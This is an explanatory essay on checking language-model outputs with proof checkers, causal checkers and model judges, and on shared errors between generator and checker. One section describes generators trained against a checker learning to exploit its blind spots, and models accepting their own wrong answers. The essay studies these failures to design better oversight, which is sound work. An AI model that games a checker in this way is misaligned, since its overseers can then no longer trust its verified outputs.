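Taking a majority vote over repeated runs doesn't make a causal checker's calculation more reliable, because a program that runs the same calculation on the same graph and records gets the same verdict every time. Only the steps that a language model performs can vary, such as translating a sentence into a structured claim. Voting would correct an occasional slip in those steps, but if the model reads "lowers" as a mere correlation more than half the time, voting would make that misreading more frequent.

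### Correct answers lost to the check

The checker in the first example discards one correct answer in twenty, but real checkers can discard a much larger share. Iyengar studied software agents that had one attempt at fixing each fault, with a language model judging the result. Filtering at a fixed threshold lowered the share of faults fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected good repairs. A company might accept that loss if bad repairs were dangerous enough. With more attempts, the loss matters less because another good repair may pass, and the best threshold becomes stricter.

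Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, measured the trade-off by fixing the share of correct solutions that a checker may reject and recording how many wrong ones it caught. The checker judged written solutions to university-level competition problems, without a formal proof checker. The table gives the share of wrong solutions caught when the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b was the checker.

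| Method | No correct solutions rejected | Up to 5% rejected | Up to 10% rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated votes | 0% | 38.4% | 45.5% |
| OSVerify | 0% | 70.4% | 77.9% |
| OSVerify with extra training | 85.8% | 89.6% | 92.3% |

OSVerify, their own method, searches the solution for possible errors, first as a whole and then in smaller and smaller pieces. It then checks whether each alleged error is real and serious, and rejects the solution if it finds even one such error.

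In the middle column, the trained version has a T of at least 95% and an F of 10.4%, almost the same as the checker in the first example. If the generator is right 80% of the time, about 97% of the solutions the trained version accepts would be correct, compared with 86% for repeated votes. These figures are somewhat optimistic because Nie and colleagues did not address how to choose the threshold in advance. On research-level problems, the trained version caught only 62% of wrong solutions at the same limit.

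### Is checking easier than generating?

The case for adding a checker usually starts from the idea that checking is easier than generating. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) gives the standard argument that a generator has to search a vast space of possible answers, while a checker has to examine only one. Anyone with a checker can turn it into a generator by trying candidates until one passes, so the extra work in generating is the search. The P versus NP problem, which is still open, is whether that search can be avoided in general.

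*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) notes that most studies of language models find checking easier than generating, but it cites an exception in software testing. There, models were better at writing statements of what a program should output than at telling which such statements were correct. The results of Nie and colleagues suggest that checking can be hard because finding an unknown error in a long proof is itself a search. Their method works by separating that search from the easier job of confirming a specific error.

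Models are somewhat better at recognising facts than at producing them. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained small models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and the models learned to recognise each fact before they could produce it. The paper also tested GPT-5.4 on the scores of basketball games from around 2013. The model gave the right score 50% of the time, accepted a correct score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. With those figures, the formula implies that a check by the same model would raise accuracy from 50% to 87% among the answers it accepts, but would reject 54% of all answers. This estimate is probably optimistic, because the wrong scores in the test were altered versions of the right ones, and a model may find its own wrong answers more convincing.

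Models were worse at checking answers than at generating them when a fact had changed. After Davidson and colleagues retrained their models with a new answer, the models generated it, but when checking they still accepted the old answer as well. A hospital that used a language model to check treatment advice could face the same problem after a change in guidelines.

### Proof checkers

A formal proof is the best case for checking because it contains every step needed to judge it. The checker needs the axioms and the rules of logic, but no facts about the world. Apart from bugs in the checker, its F is zero, so the formula becomes pT/pT, or 100% for any generator that is ever right. This also removes the ceiling on repeated sampling. Accepted proofs from a generator that succeeds once in a thousand attempts are as reliable as those from one that always succeeds, though they take longer to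 produce.

Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it does not matter if a language model invents nonsense in a proof, because the checker rejects it and the model tries again. This is a large part of why machine-checked mathematics and software verification have advanced so fast in 2026. Galois, a company that sells formal verification, lists recent examples in *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This*. AI systems have helped solve several problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and have translated proofs that won Fields Medals into Lean.

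Ordinary software tests check only a sample of cases. *Grading the Graders* (2026) explains that such a check can refute a claim but cannot certify it, because the claim may fail on a case that wasn't sampled.

Even a perfect proof checker guarantees only the statement it was given. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle et al., 2026) reproduced an earlier method in which a language model writes programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. On one benchmark, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. But 94.7% of the accepted programs contained no statement of what the result should be, so the verifier had proved little more than that they were well formed and would finish running.

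Vempaty and colleagues' own system requires every program to refer to a written specification. On two other benchmarks, 11.5% and 14.8% of its verified programs still failed hidden tests, so 85% to 89% of the programs it accepted did what the user wanted. Some of those failures may have causes other than a bad specification.

### Causal checkers

Judging a causal claim requires evidence from outside the claim. "The drug lowers recovery" may be true in one hospital and false in another, and logic alone is not enough to determine where it is true. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, similarly distinguishes formal proofs, where the problem fully determines the answer, from tasks such as medical diagnosis, where the answer depends on information that may be missing.

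Part of the work is still easier to check than to do. Once the hospital has a graph, a program can quickly test whether an analysis adjusts for the right variables. But noticing that the graph leaves out severity takes the same knowledge of doctors and patients as giving good advice, so checking that part has little or no advantage over generating it.

A causal checker makes errors even when its graph is right, because it works from a limited number of records. Suppose it accepts the claim that a drug helps only if the 95% confidence interval for the drug's effect is entirely above zero. A useless drug then passes 2.5% of the time. With the hospital's 1,000 records, a drug that raises recovery by 10 points passes about 86% of the time, but one that raises it by 5 points passes only about a third of the time, so the checker would reject most correct claims about benefits that small. With 4,000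 records, the 5-point drug would also pass about 86% of the time.

More records do not help when the graph is wrong. A hospital could have unlimited data but a graph that omits an important confounder for 5% of the questions, so that the checker gives the opposite of the right verdict on those. If the generator is as accurate on those questions as on the others, T is 95% and F is 5%. The ceiling is then 98.7% for a generator that is right 80% of the time and 92.7% for one that is right 40% of the time. Further sampling and repeated checks do not raise the ceiling either, and it is lower if the generator tends to be wrong on the same questions as the graph.

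The hospital would not know these rates in advance. A proof checker's F follows from its design, but a causal checker's F has to be estimated by testing it on claims whose truth is already known, for example from randomized trials. If a checker accepted 20 of 200 claims known to be false, the 95% interval for F would run from about 6% to 14%. For the weaker generator, with T at 95%, the share of accepted answers that are correct could then range from 82% to 92%.

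Using another language model to judge whether answers are correct is risky. In the hardest group of problems that Rao and colleagues studied, human experts found 49% of the accepted answers wrong, while two language models put the figure at 24% and 13%. Accepted answers need checking as well as doubtful ones. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (Hajihashemi and Shen, 2026) describes a system that sends a small random share of accepted answers to a trusted but expensive judge, because a checker that accepts too many answers would otherwise get no feedback on its mistakes.

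## When generator and checker make the same mistake

Suppose a generator answers 80% of questions correctly, and a checker accepts 95% of correct answers (T) and 10% of wrong ones (F). If those rates hold in use, 97.4% of the accepted answers are correct. But suppose the developers measured F on a test set of mistakes that other people made up, and the checker accepts half of the mistakes this generator actually makes. It then passes 100 wrong answers in every 1,000 questions instead of 20, so only 760 of the 860 accepted answers are correct, or 88.4% instead of 97.4%.

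F can be this much higher on the generator's own mistakes if both components start from the same false premise. A *shared error* is a mistake that the generator makes and the checker also misses, more often than chance would predict. Let *s* be the share of the generator's wrong answers that follow from a premise the checker also uses, so that it accepts all of them, and suppose it accepts 10% of the others. Then

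F = s + (1 − s) × 0.10

The table keeps the generator at 80% and T at 95%.

| Wrong answers that follow from a common premise | F | Accepted answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 97.4% |
| 10% | 19% | 95.2% |
| 25% | 32.5% | 92.1% |
| 44% | 50% | 88.4% |
| 100% | 100% | 79.2% |

In the last row, accepted answers are slightly worse than unchecked ones because the checker passes every wrong answer but still rejects one correct answer in twenty. Improving the checker on other kinds of mistake hardly helps once *s* is large. When *s* is 44%, a checker that caught every mistake outside the common premise would raise the share of correct answers only from 88.4% to 89.5%.

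### N-version programming

Software engineers faced this problem with *N-version programming*, which Chen and Avizienis proposed in 1978. Separate teams write the same program from one specification, and a computer runs all the versions on each input and takes the majority output. If three versions each fail on 1% of inputs and their failures are independent, two or more fail together on about 0.03% of inputs.

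In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes their experiment. Working without contact with one another, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 test cases, and the researchers then ran every version on a million random inputs. The versions failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Later analysis traced most of the joint failures to a few kinds of fault, mainly in geometric calculations.

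Eckhardt and Lee had published an explanation the year before, which Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, summarise. Some inputs are hard for everyone. Let θ(x) be the probability that a newly written program fails on input x. Two programs written separately both fail with probability

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

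If two programs are assumed to fail independently, their joint failure rate is (E[θ])², where θ is the probability that a program fails on a given input. This omits the variance of θ, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. Suppose each program fails on a random half of the hardest tenth of inputs and never on the rest. Each program then fails 5% of the time, so the predicted joint failure rate under independence is 0.25%. The true rate is 0.1 × 0.5², or 2.5%, which is ten times higher, even if the programmers never communicated.

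Littlewood and Miller extended this to programs that come from different processes, A and B. The variance then becomes a covariance:

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

If the inputs that are hard for A are easy for B, the covariance is negative, and the two fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. This is the theoretical case for making the checker a different kind of system from the generator.

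Almeida and colleagues tested the idea with old human-written programs and new ones written by 14 language models. They counted a pair as failing only if both programs failed on the same input, much as a wrong answer gets through a gate only if the generator and the checker both fail. The table shows how many times less often a pair failed than a single program, for two of their three tasks. The last row shows the ratio expected if the programs failed independently, which is the reciprocal of the single program's failure rate.

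| Pair | Task "Factovisors", single program fails 1 time in 100,000 | Task "3n+1", single program fails 1 time in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Two human programs | 212 | 168 |
| Two language-model programs | 119 | 3,345 |
| One of each | 407 | 6,342 |
| Independent failures | 100,000 | 10,000 |

Pairs that combined a human-written program with one written by a language model did best on both tasks. On 3n+1, about 43% of human programs failed on each of 3,725 test inputs, while programs from commercial language models failed on those inputs about 2.5% of the time. For some groups of programs on that task, the two programs in a mixed pair failed together less often than they would have if their failures were independent. On Factovisors, mixing gave less than a hundredth of the benefit that independent failures would have given. All these ratios are unstable because, at such low failure rates, they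 depend on a handful of faulty programs.

### Programs by coding agents

Ron and colleagues repeated the Knight and Leveson experiment with coding agents. They tried 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 acceptance tests. When these 48 programs were run on a million inputs, two or more failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. The most common fault was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs tested the circle that passes through all three points, which for a long, flat triangle is much larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

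Majority voting still helped. The 17,296 possible trios averaged 131 failures, compared with 387 for a single program. But one program accounted for 56% of all failures, and the other 47 averaged 173, so much of the gain came from outvoting that program. Ron and colleagues report that 11,844 trios never failed. Of these, 10,296 were bound to succeed because they included at least two of the 27 faultless programs. Of the 7,000 trios with two or more faulty programs, only 22% never failed.

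In the broadest recent study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion with more varied tasks. They had twelve models solve 224 contest problems in five programming languages, using three styles of prompt. They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests and had the rest vote in groups of three or five. They then compared the improvement from voting with the improvement expected if the programs failed independently.

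| Members of the group | Gain achieved, groups of three | Gain achieved, groups of five |
|---|---|---|
| Any programs | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| From different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| From the same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |

Five votes raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, whereas five independent votes would have raised it to roughly 0.95. Changing the programming language helped less than changing the model, and changing the prompt made almost no difference. The strongest pair of models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, reached 0.97, slightly below the 0.98 that GPT-OSS reached alone.

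Nogueira and colleagues also read roughly 650 faulty programs. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, yet most made the same underlying mistake of using a grid's overall size and ignoring how its values were arranged. Counting joint failures can therefore understate how much two programs have in common. The study did not include the largest frontier models, and its stronger models had more distinctive failures, so the fractions may be higher today for groups of different models. Different samples from one strong model still tended to fail together.

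### Models as checkers of models

Woollacott (2026), in *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs*, reports that British business leaders are already using one AI system to check another, and that 56% of them had made a major decision based on an AI-generated insight that turned out to be wrong or misleading.

How much checking helps depends on which model does it. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tests 37 open-weight models on nine benchmarks in mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge. It measures the gain from checking as the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the generator's unaided accuracy. On this measure, the checker with an F of 10% gains 17.4 points, and an otherwise identical checker with an F of 50% gains 8.4.

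Checking helped most when the checker came from a different model family, less when it came from the same family, and least when a model checked its own answers. Models that were better at solving the problems accepted more of the wrong answers from themselves and their own family. Lu and colleagues also found that the more similar two models' written solutions were, the more wrong answers the checker accepted.

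Two other factors may explain part of this pattern. The Qwen3 models checked their work unprompted in 96% of their solutions and the DeepSeek models in 73%, so a second check by the same model had fewer errors left to find. Also, when a strong model checked solutions from other families, the generator was often the weaker model, which left more room for improvement. Neither factor explains why checkers accepted more wrong solutions when they were more similar to the generator.

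*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measures how much more leniently models judge their own mistakes than those of other models. Six small open-weight models answered questions about medical scans and tissue samples, then each judged its own answers in a fresh session. On average, they accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers. Every model then judged the wrong answers of all six, without being told which model had written them. After adjustment for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each generator's errors were, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the checker had written it. At those ratios, a model that accepts half of the other models' errors would accept 70% to 90% of its own.

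When a model's first answer was wrong and it solved the problem again without seeing that answer, the new answer repeated the error or was compatible with it in 79.0% of cases. Feedback from the check did not help either. After five rounds of revision, between 67% and 96% of initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, were still wrong and had been accepted. Average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%.

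### Two programs, one wrong definition

A checker can share the generator's errors without being a language model. In *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent*, Rovai (2026) describes his own project, which compared two public catalogues of satellites and debris. One task was to count the objects that one catalogue listed as gone and the other as still in orbit. A Python program counted them from the source files, and a database query counted them again from a graph built from the same files. Both gave 932, and the software reported that all its cross-checks agreed, but the best current figure is 220.

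Both routes imported the same list of status codes that meant an object was gone, and the programs treated every other code as "in orbit". But in one catalogue a record covers a single phase of a flight, and its code gives the event that ended the phase. The record for the Gemini 8 spacecraft ends when it docks with another vehicle, while the other catalogue records its landing. The programs counted this as a contradiction, along with some 500 other dockings and attachments. After reading the catalogue's documentation, Rovai made a first correction that gave a count of 261. This was also wrong, because the correction treated every object that had exploded or collided as destroyed.

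Rovai then gave the faulty program to three Claude models and asked for a second way to count the objects. In some requests Rovai asked for an independent check, in some Rovai banned shared code, and in some Rovai included the catalogue's definitions of the codes. Of 75 programs, 72 returned 932, including 29 of the 30 written with the definitions. Many had new variable names and comments citing the documentation, so a reviewer could easily have taken them for independent work. Only one program would have exposed the fault, because it stopped at the codes that nobody had classified.

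This evidence comes from one project and one family of models, so it doesn't establish a general rate. It does show that a shared definition can completely defeat a check. Two programs that import the same list give each code the same meaning, whereas two students can interpret the same specification differently.

### When checking by the same model works

The evidence against self-checking comes mainly from tests in which the checker had only the question and the answer. *VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) also gave its checker the source files and tools for recalculating figures. A model made ten attempts at an office task, such as a financial report, and the same model then checked them. One part of the system examined points on which the attempts disagreed, and another looked for evidence against the points on which they agreed. The checker then chose the best attempt and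 revised it. Across five benchmarks, this raised the average score over a single attempt by 6.2 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 6.4 points for Claude Opus 4.8.

On one benchmark of banking, law and consulting tasks, choosing among Claude's ten attempts improved the score by 6.1 points where the attempts disagreed but by only 0.6 where they agreed, although 34% of the values on which all ten agreed were wrong. In about 70% of the shared errors that remained, the checker had correctly confirmed an intermediate result, but the mistake was in a later step. When Zhang and colleagues let the system write new checking instructions based on its failures, it added a warning not to treat a recalculation that matches the other attempts as confirmation.

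Asking the model a narrower question can also help. Jin and colleagues had the model answer the medical question again, then turn any conflict between the two answers into a small visual test, such as which side of the image a mark is on. The model performed that test without seeing either answer, and a final step kept the original answer only if the observation supported it. Averaged over the datasets, this reduced F from 73% to 40%. The paper's accuracy figures imply that T also fell, from 84% to 62%. For a generator that is right 41% of the time, the share of accepted answers that are correct would rise from about 45% to 52%, but the procedure would also reject many more correct answers. Its F was lower than the best alternative's by 19 points in the results table and 14.6 in the abstract.

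Another possible remedy is to train a model to check its own work. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained three small Qwen models to judge whether their own solutions to mathematics problems were correct. The smallest model's accuracy in judging solutions from a DeepSeek model rose from 45.6% to 62.3%, while ordinary training in solving problems left it at 46.0%. For the largest, with 7 billion parameters, the two kinds of training gave nearly the same result (69.5% and 68.8%). These figures measure how well the models checked another model's work and do not separate false acceptances from false rejections, so they cannot show whether the trained models still accepted too many of their own errors.

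### How a causal checker comes to share errors

None of these studies tested a causal checker, whose main advantage is that it works differently from a language model. A program that derives an adjustment formula and applies it to records gets the same result however persuasive the generator's paragraph is. It may also fail on different questions than a language model does, so the covariance in Littlewood and Miller's formula could be small. Almeida and colleagues' mixed pairs indirectly support this.

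But the difference is in the calculation, which depends on inputs that the generator may share. The most obvious of these is the records. Suppose the hospital's experts drew a correct graph that includes severity, but clerks mistakenly recorded half of the severe patients as "mild", regardless of treatment. The checker adjusts for severity as it should and gets the following figures.

| Recorded severity | Share of patients | Recovery if treated | Recovery if untreated |
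|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 75% | 63.3% | 75.6% |
| Severe | 25% | 50.0% | 40.0% |
| Adjusted average | | 60.0% | 66.7% |

The drug raises recovery by 10 points, but the checker estimates that it lowers recovery by almost 7. A language model that has read a summary of the same records also advises against the drug, and the checker accepts the advice. Neither a better causal graph nor a better language model would prevent this, because the fault is in the data that the checker and the language model share.

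The translator that turns a sentence into a structured claim is another shared input. If the generator translates its own claims, its misreading of a word such as "lowers" carries over into the check. Asking the same model for an independent translation may not help much, judging by Rovai's 72 programs and the repeated errors that Jin and colleagues found. A fixed rule would be safer. For example, the hospital could require the program to treat all treatment advice as claims about interventions, whatever verb the generator used.

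If the generator drafted the causal graph, the graph can omit the same confounders as the generator's advice, and the checker can then pass a wrong answer. Every such answer counts toward *s* in the formula for F, and improving the checker's arithmetic does not reduce *s*.

### Training the generator against the checker

Dependence can also develop over time. Suppose a company trains its generator with reinforcement learning and rewards an answer only if the checker accepts it. A wrong answer that passes gets the same reward as a correct one, so training leaves the generator with the mistakes that the checker misses.

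If training raises the generator's accuracy from 80% to 90% and every answer now passes, including the wrong ones, then F on this generator's errors is 100%. The check adds nothing, and 10% of accepted answers are wrong. If the company still used its old values for T and F, it would calculate that 98.8% of accepted answers were correct, and it would take the higher pass rate as a further sign of improvement.

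Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, cites research in which generators learned to exploit language-model checkers. Rule-based checkers instead rejected more correct answers as the generator grew stronger and expressed them in more varied ways. Xin also cites a finding that consistent checker errors can make training stall or collapse, depending on the pattern of the errors as well as their frequency.

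A causal checker with a wrong graph makes errors of this consistent kind. If the hospital's graph omits severity, the checker always rewards the advice to stop the drug and penalises the correct advice, so a generator that started with the right answer would learn the wrong one. Developers can produce a milder version of this effect without any training, by trying several prompts and keeping the one with the highest pass rate. One protection is to measure F on a separate set of trial results that nobody uses for training or for choosing prompts.

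### Measuring shared errors

Before running any test, developers can list what the generator and the checker share. Rovai compared what his two programs imported and found the same four lists of codes and the same two file loaders in both. For the hospital, the list would include the patient records, the definitions of the variables, the model that translates sentences and whoever drew the graph. Agreement between generator and checker doesn't show whether any item on the list is right, so someone has to compare each item with an outside source, such as the original patient files.

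*Planted errors* show which mistakes the checker misses. A developer takes analyses known to be correct and damages each in one way, for example by reversing an effect, adjusting for a mediator or leaving out a confounder. Damaging the inputs is just as important. In a simulated hospital where the developer has set the drug's true effect, the developer can delete severity from the graph, the records or both, and count how many wrong answers pass. The checker also needs to be tested on correct answers, which it may wrongly reject. Xin describes an earlier audit that rewrote correct mathematical answers in equivalent forms, so that any rejection was a mistake. Four checkers given identical answers differed by as much as 41.3 percentage points.

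Planted errors do not show how often the generator makes each kind of mistake. If the checker accepts a share F_k of errors of kind k, and a share w_k of the generator's errors are of that kind, then

F = Σ w_k F_k

Suppose the checker catches every reversed effect, accepts 10% of analyses that adjust for a mediator, and accepts every analysis that omits a confounder missing from its graph. If these errors make up 45%, 50% and 5% of a test set of flawed analyses, respectively, then F, the share of flawed analyses the checker accepts, is 10%. If they make up 20%, 33% and 47% of a generator's errors, F is about 50%.

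Developers can measure F directly from *collected errors*. They have the generator answer questions whose true answers they know, then run its wrong answers through the checker. A generator that is right 80% of the time needs about 250 questions to produce 50 errors. If the checker accepts 25 of the 50, the 95% interval for F is about 36% to 64%, which rules out 10%. If developers calculated the answer key from the hospital's own records and graph, shared errors would count as correct.

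The 50 errors should also come from many different questions. Xin sampled eight answers to each of about 25,000 mathematics problems and found a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's errors on answers to the same problem. For estimating an error rate, eight such answers are worth

8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53) ≈ 1.7

independent ones. Some of this correlation may simply reflect how hard each problem is. Panels of different checkers have a similar weakness, and Xin cites a study in which nine language-model judges provided about as much information as two independent votes.

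A test of independence can then show whether the same questions defeat both components. Nogueira and colleagues compare the number of joint failures with the number expected by chance, and developers can adapt the method. For each of *n* questions, they record whether the generator answers wrongly and whether the checker accepts a planted wrong answer. If the generator fails on *a* questions and the checker on *b*, independence predicts *ab*/*n* joint failures, with a standard deviation of

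√[ab(n − a)(n − b) / (n²(n − 1))]

With 1,000 questions, 200 generator failures and 100 checker failures, the expected number of shared failures is 20 if the failures are independent, with a standard deviation of 3.8. If the developers find 60, the excess is more than ten standard deviations, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The checker has then missed 30% of the planted errors on questions the generator got wrong, but only 5% on the others.

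Even a result close to 20 would not rule out shared errors, because the planted answers may contain different mistakes from the generator's own. Jin and colleagues' design addresses this by having developers collect wrong answers to the same questions from several generators, hide their origin, and compare how often the checker accepts each generator's errors. If it accepts far more errors from the generator it is meant to supervise than from the others, the two probably share a premise, which developers can look for in the accepted answers.

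## Recognising that the check cannot decide

A blind spot shared by the generator and checker does less harm if the checker can return "no verdict" when its graph or records cannot support an answer. To do so, it must detect each situation in which a check fails to settle a claim. LawZero's "noprediction" output has a different purpose, which is to withhold answers that might cause harm, even well-founded ones.

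### Five kinds of inconclusive check

| Reason | Hospital example | Signal | Would more records of the same kind help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The graph lacks a variable | "The drug shortens hospital stays" | Nothing in the graph matches the outcome | No |
| The effect is not identifiable | Nobody recorded severity | A search for a formula without *do* fails | No |
| The estimate is too imprecise | The claimed benefit is at least 8 points, and the interval runs from 4 to 16 | Some values in the interval make the claim true and others make it false | Yes |
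| The case lies outside the data | The patient is a child, and the records cover only adults | Few or no comparable patients, treated or untreated | No |
| Generator and checker disagree | The generator objects that a new strain resists the drug | The conflict remains after a check for translation errors | Perhaps |

Every ordinary rejection is also a disagreement between the generator and the check. A disagreement makes the check inconclusive only when the generator's reason concerns something that cannot be tested against the graph and records, such as the new strain.

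Imprecision is the easiest problem to fix. To show that a true benefit of 10 points exceeds 8, the hospital would need an interval of less than 2 points on either side, which takes about ten times as many records.

Cases outside the data are easier to miss. Suppose doctors had given the drug to every severe patient. A statistical model that assumes the same benefit for everyone would apply the mild patients' 10-point benefit to the severe ones and could report a narrow interval. Without that assumption, anywhere from none to all of the severe patients might have recovered untreated, so the average effect could be between −20 and +30 points. A program can detect this gap in the data by estimating each kind of patient's chance of getting the drug. *Information-Theoretic Causal Bounds under Unmeasured Confounding* (Jung and Kang, 2026) requires this chance to stay away from 0 and 1, a condition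 called *positivity*.

The ID algorithm is an exact test for identifiability. It finds a formula for an effect whenever the graph and observational data allow one (Maringgele and Etesami, 2026, *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification*). If the hospital's graph includes severity as an unrecorded common cause, the algorithm reports that the effect is not identifiable. A graph that omits severity passes this test, just as it passes DoVerifier.

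### The hospital without severity

Even when an effect is not identifiable, the records limit what it can be. Of the hospital's 1,000 patients, 500 got the drug and 290 of those recovered. Those 290 would still have recovered if everyone had got it. The records don't show how the 500 untreated patients would have fared with the drug, so anywhere from none to all of them might have recovered. The total number of recoveries would therefore be between 290 and 790, or 29% to 79% of patients.

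Bellot and Dhir (2026), in *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification*, give the general formula, with x′ for not getting the treatment:

P(x, y) ≤ P(y | do(x)) ≤ P(x, y) + P(x′)

By the same reasoning, if nobody gets the drug, the 360 untreated patients who recovered would still recover, and anywhere from none to all of the 500 treated patients could too. The overall recovery rate would therefore be between 36% and 86%.

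The lowest possible effect is 29 − 86 = −57 points, and the highest is 79 − 36 = +43. At −57, no untreated patient would have recovered with the drug, and every treated patient would have recovered without it. That is hard to believe, but nothing in the records contradicts it.

The range is 100 points wide whenever treatment and outcome are both yes-or-no variables, because the two unknown groups together make up all the patients. Its lower end is minus the share of patients who were either treated and did not recover (21%) or untreated and recovered (36%), which gives −57 points. Its upper end is the share who were either treated and recovered (29%) or untreated and did not recover (14%), which gives 43 points. The lower end can never be above zero and the upper end can never be below it, so the range always includes zero. Without further assumptions, records like these can therefore never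 establish that a treatment helps.

A range of possible values can still settle some claims. Here, it shows that "the drug lowers recovery by 60 points" is false and that "at least 30% would recover if nobody got the drug" is true. A checker should compare the claim with the range before abstaining.

More records remove sampling error but do not change this range. Bellot and Dhir trained a neural network on simulated causal models to estimate such ranges directly from data. In tests with two yes-or-no variables, its ranges for several kinds of causal question averaged 0.70 wide with 10 records and 0.63 with 400. An older sampling method also reached 0.63 with 400 records, but took about 1.5 seconds, compared with 25 milliseconds for the network. The network's speed would suit a checker that runs before every action, if the method works as well on larger graphs.

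### What assumptions can add

Stronger assumptions give narrower ranges but make the conclusion less credible, a trade-off that the economist Charles Manski emphasised (Maringgele, 2025, *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals*). The hospital could try two such assumptions.

| Assumption | Recovery with the drug | Recovery without it | Effect in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29% to 79% | 36% to 86% | −57 to +43 |
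| The drug never prevents a recovery | 65% to 79% | 36% to 65% | 0 to +43 |
| Given the same care, treated patients would do no better than untreated ones | 58% to 79% | 36% to 72% | −14 to +43 |

Under the assumption in the second row, the 360 untreated patients who recovered would also have recovered with the drug, so at least 650 would recover if everyone got it. The assumption itself rules out harm, so it would be circular for a checker to use it to test whether the drug is harmful.

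The assumption in the last row is easier to defend because doctors know that they gave the drug mainly to sicker patients, even if nobody recorded how sick each one was. Under this assumption, untreated patients would have recovered at least 58% of the time with the drug, and treated patients at most 72% of the time without it. The misleading 14-point deficit is therefore the worst case. The checker still cannot determine whether the drug helps, but it can reject any claim that the drug lowers recovery by more than 14 points.

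### Limiting the hidden confounder

A *sensitivity model* assumes that a hidden confounder exists and sets a limit on its strength. In one common version, the limit is a number Λ (lambda), the most by which the confounder can multiply or divide a patient's odds of getting the drug. In this hospital the overall odds are even, so with Λ at 1.5 a patient's odds lie between 2 to 3 and 3 to 2.

By Bayes' rule, this also limits how far the two groups of patients can differ. Of the treated patients, 58% recovered and 42% did not. If the untreated patients had received the drug, their shares would have to be within a factor of Λ of these. With Λ at 1.5, at least 28% would not recover, so at most 72% would. Averaging 72% with the treated patients' 58% gives a highest possible recovery rate of 65% if everyone gets the drug. The same steps give a lowest possible rate of 65% if no one gets it, so the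 drug's effect on the recovery rate is at most zero.

| Λ | Effect in points |
|---|---|
| 1 (no hidden confounder) | −14 |
| 1.2 | −21 to −8 |
| 1.5 | −28 to 0 |
| 4 | −46 to +29 |
| No limit | −57 to +43 |

The conclusion that the drug does harm therefore holds only if the hidden factor changes the odds of treatment by less than a factor of 1.5. Severity changes them by a factor of 4, since severe patients had odds of 4 to 1 and mild patients had odds of 1 to 4. A checker using a realistic Λ would return no verdict.

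Jung and Kang point out that observational data cannot determine Λ. The hospital could ask its doctors how they choose whom to treat, or measure how strongly a recorded factor such as age affects prescribing and assume that the hidden factor's effect is no stronger. Both approaches rely on judgement, so the checker's report should include the value of Λ at which its verdict would change, which is 1.5 here.

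Jung and Kang propose bounds that need no such number, only the probability of treatment. Their method also handles outcomes with no upper limit, such as the cost of care, for which counting patients as above gives no range. For a yes-or-no outcome, counting works better. It puts the hospital's recovery rate with the drug between 29% and 79%, while one of Jung and Kang's bounds would put it between about 10% and 96%.

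### Choosing an experiment

A randomized trial with both arms would identify the average effect, but one arm alone would already narrow its range. If the hospital gave the drug to a large random sample of patients, it would find that 70% recover, which narrows the effect to between −16 and +34 points. If it instead withheld the drug from a random sample, it would find that 60% recover, which narrows the effect to between −31 and +19 points. Each arm halves the range here because the hospital treated half its patients. If it had treated 80% of them, its records would leave 20 points of doubt about recovery with the drug and 80 points about recovery without it, so the arm without the drug would be far more informative.

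Maringgele and Etesami generalise this into a method for choosing experiments in advance. For each candidate, they calculate how wide the range could still be after the least helpful result, and prefer the experiment with the largest guaranteed reduction. In their example, observational data put the share of people who would recover with a treatment but not without it between 0% and 60%. Measuring recovery only with treatment, or only without it, guarantees a range of at most 50 percentage points, and measuring both guarantees at most 40. Some doubt remains even then, because no trial shows how the same person would fare both with and without treatment.

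The method can also treat an assumption as a candidate, with a penalty that reflects how hard it is to defend. The number of candidates grows quickly, and a graph with seven yes-or-no variables allows 16,384. Maringgele and Etesami found rules that eliminate an average of 50% to 88% of single experiments using only the shape of the graph. An experiment with no guaranteed benefit may still be useful, because the calculation is based only on the worst result.

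### Stated confidence and repeated answers

When the causal model cannot decide, a system may look for signs of uncertainty in the generator, most simply by asking the language model how confident it is. Ranjan, Tilaganji and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Verification*, had GPT-5.5 judge the options in 1,000 multiple-choice medical questions as true, false or unknown, and give its confidence in each judgement. In random pairs of one correct and one incorrect judgement, the correct one had the higher confidence about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. These scores are useful for deciding which answers to examine first, but too weak to replace a check.

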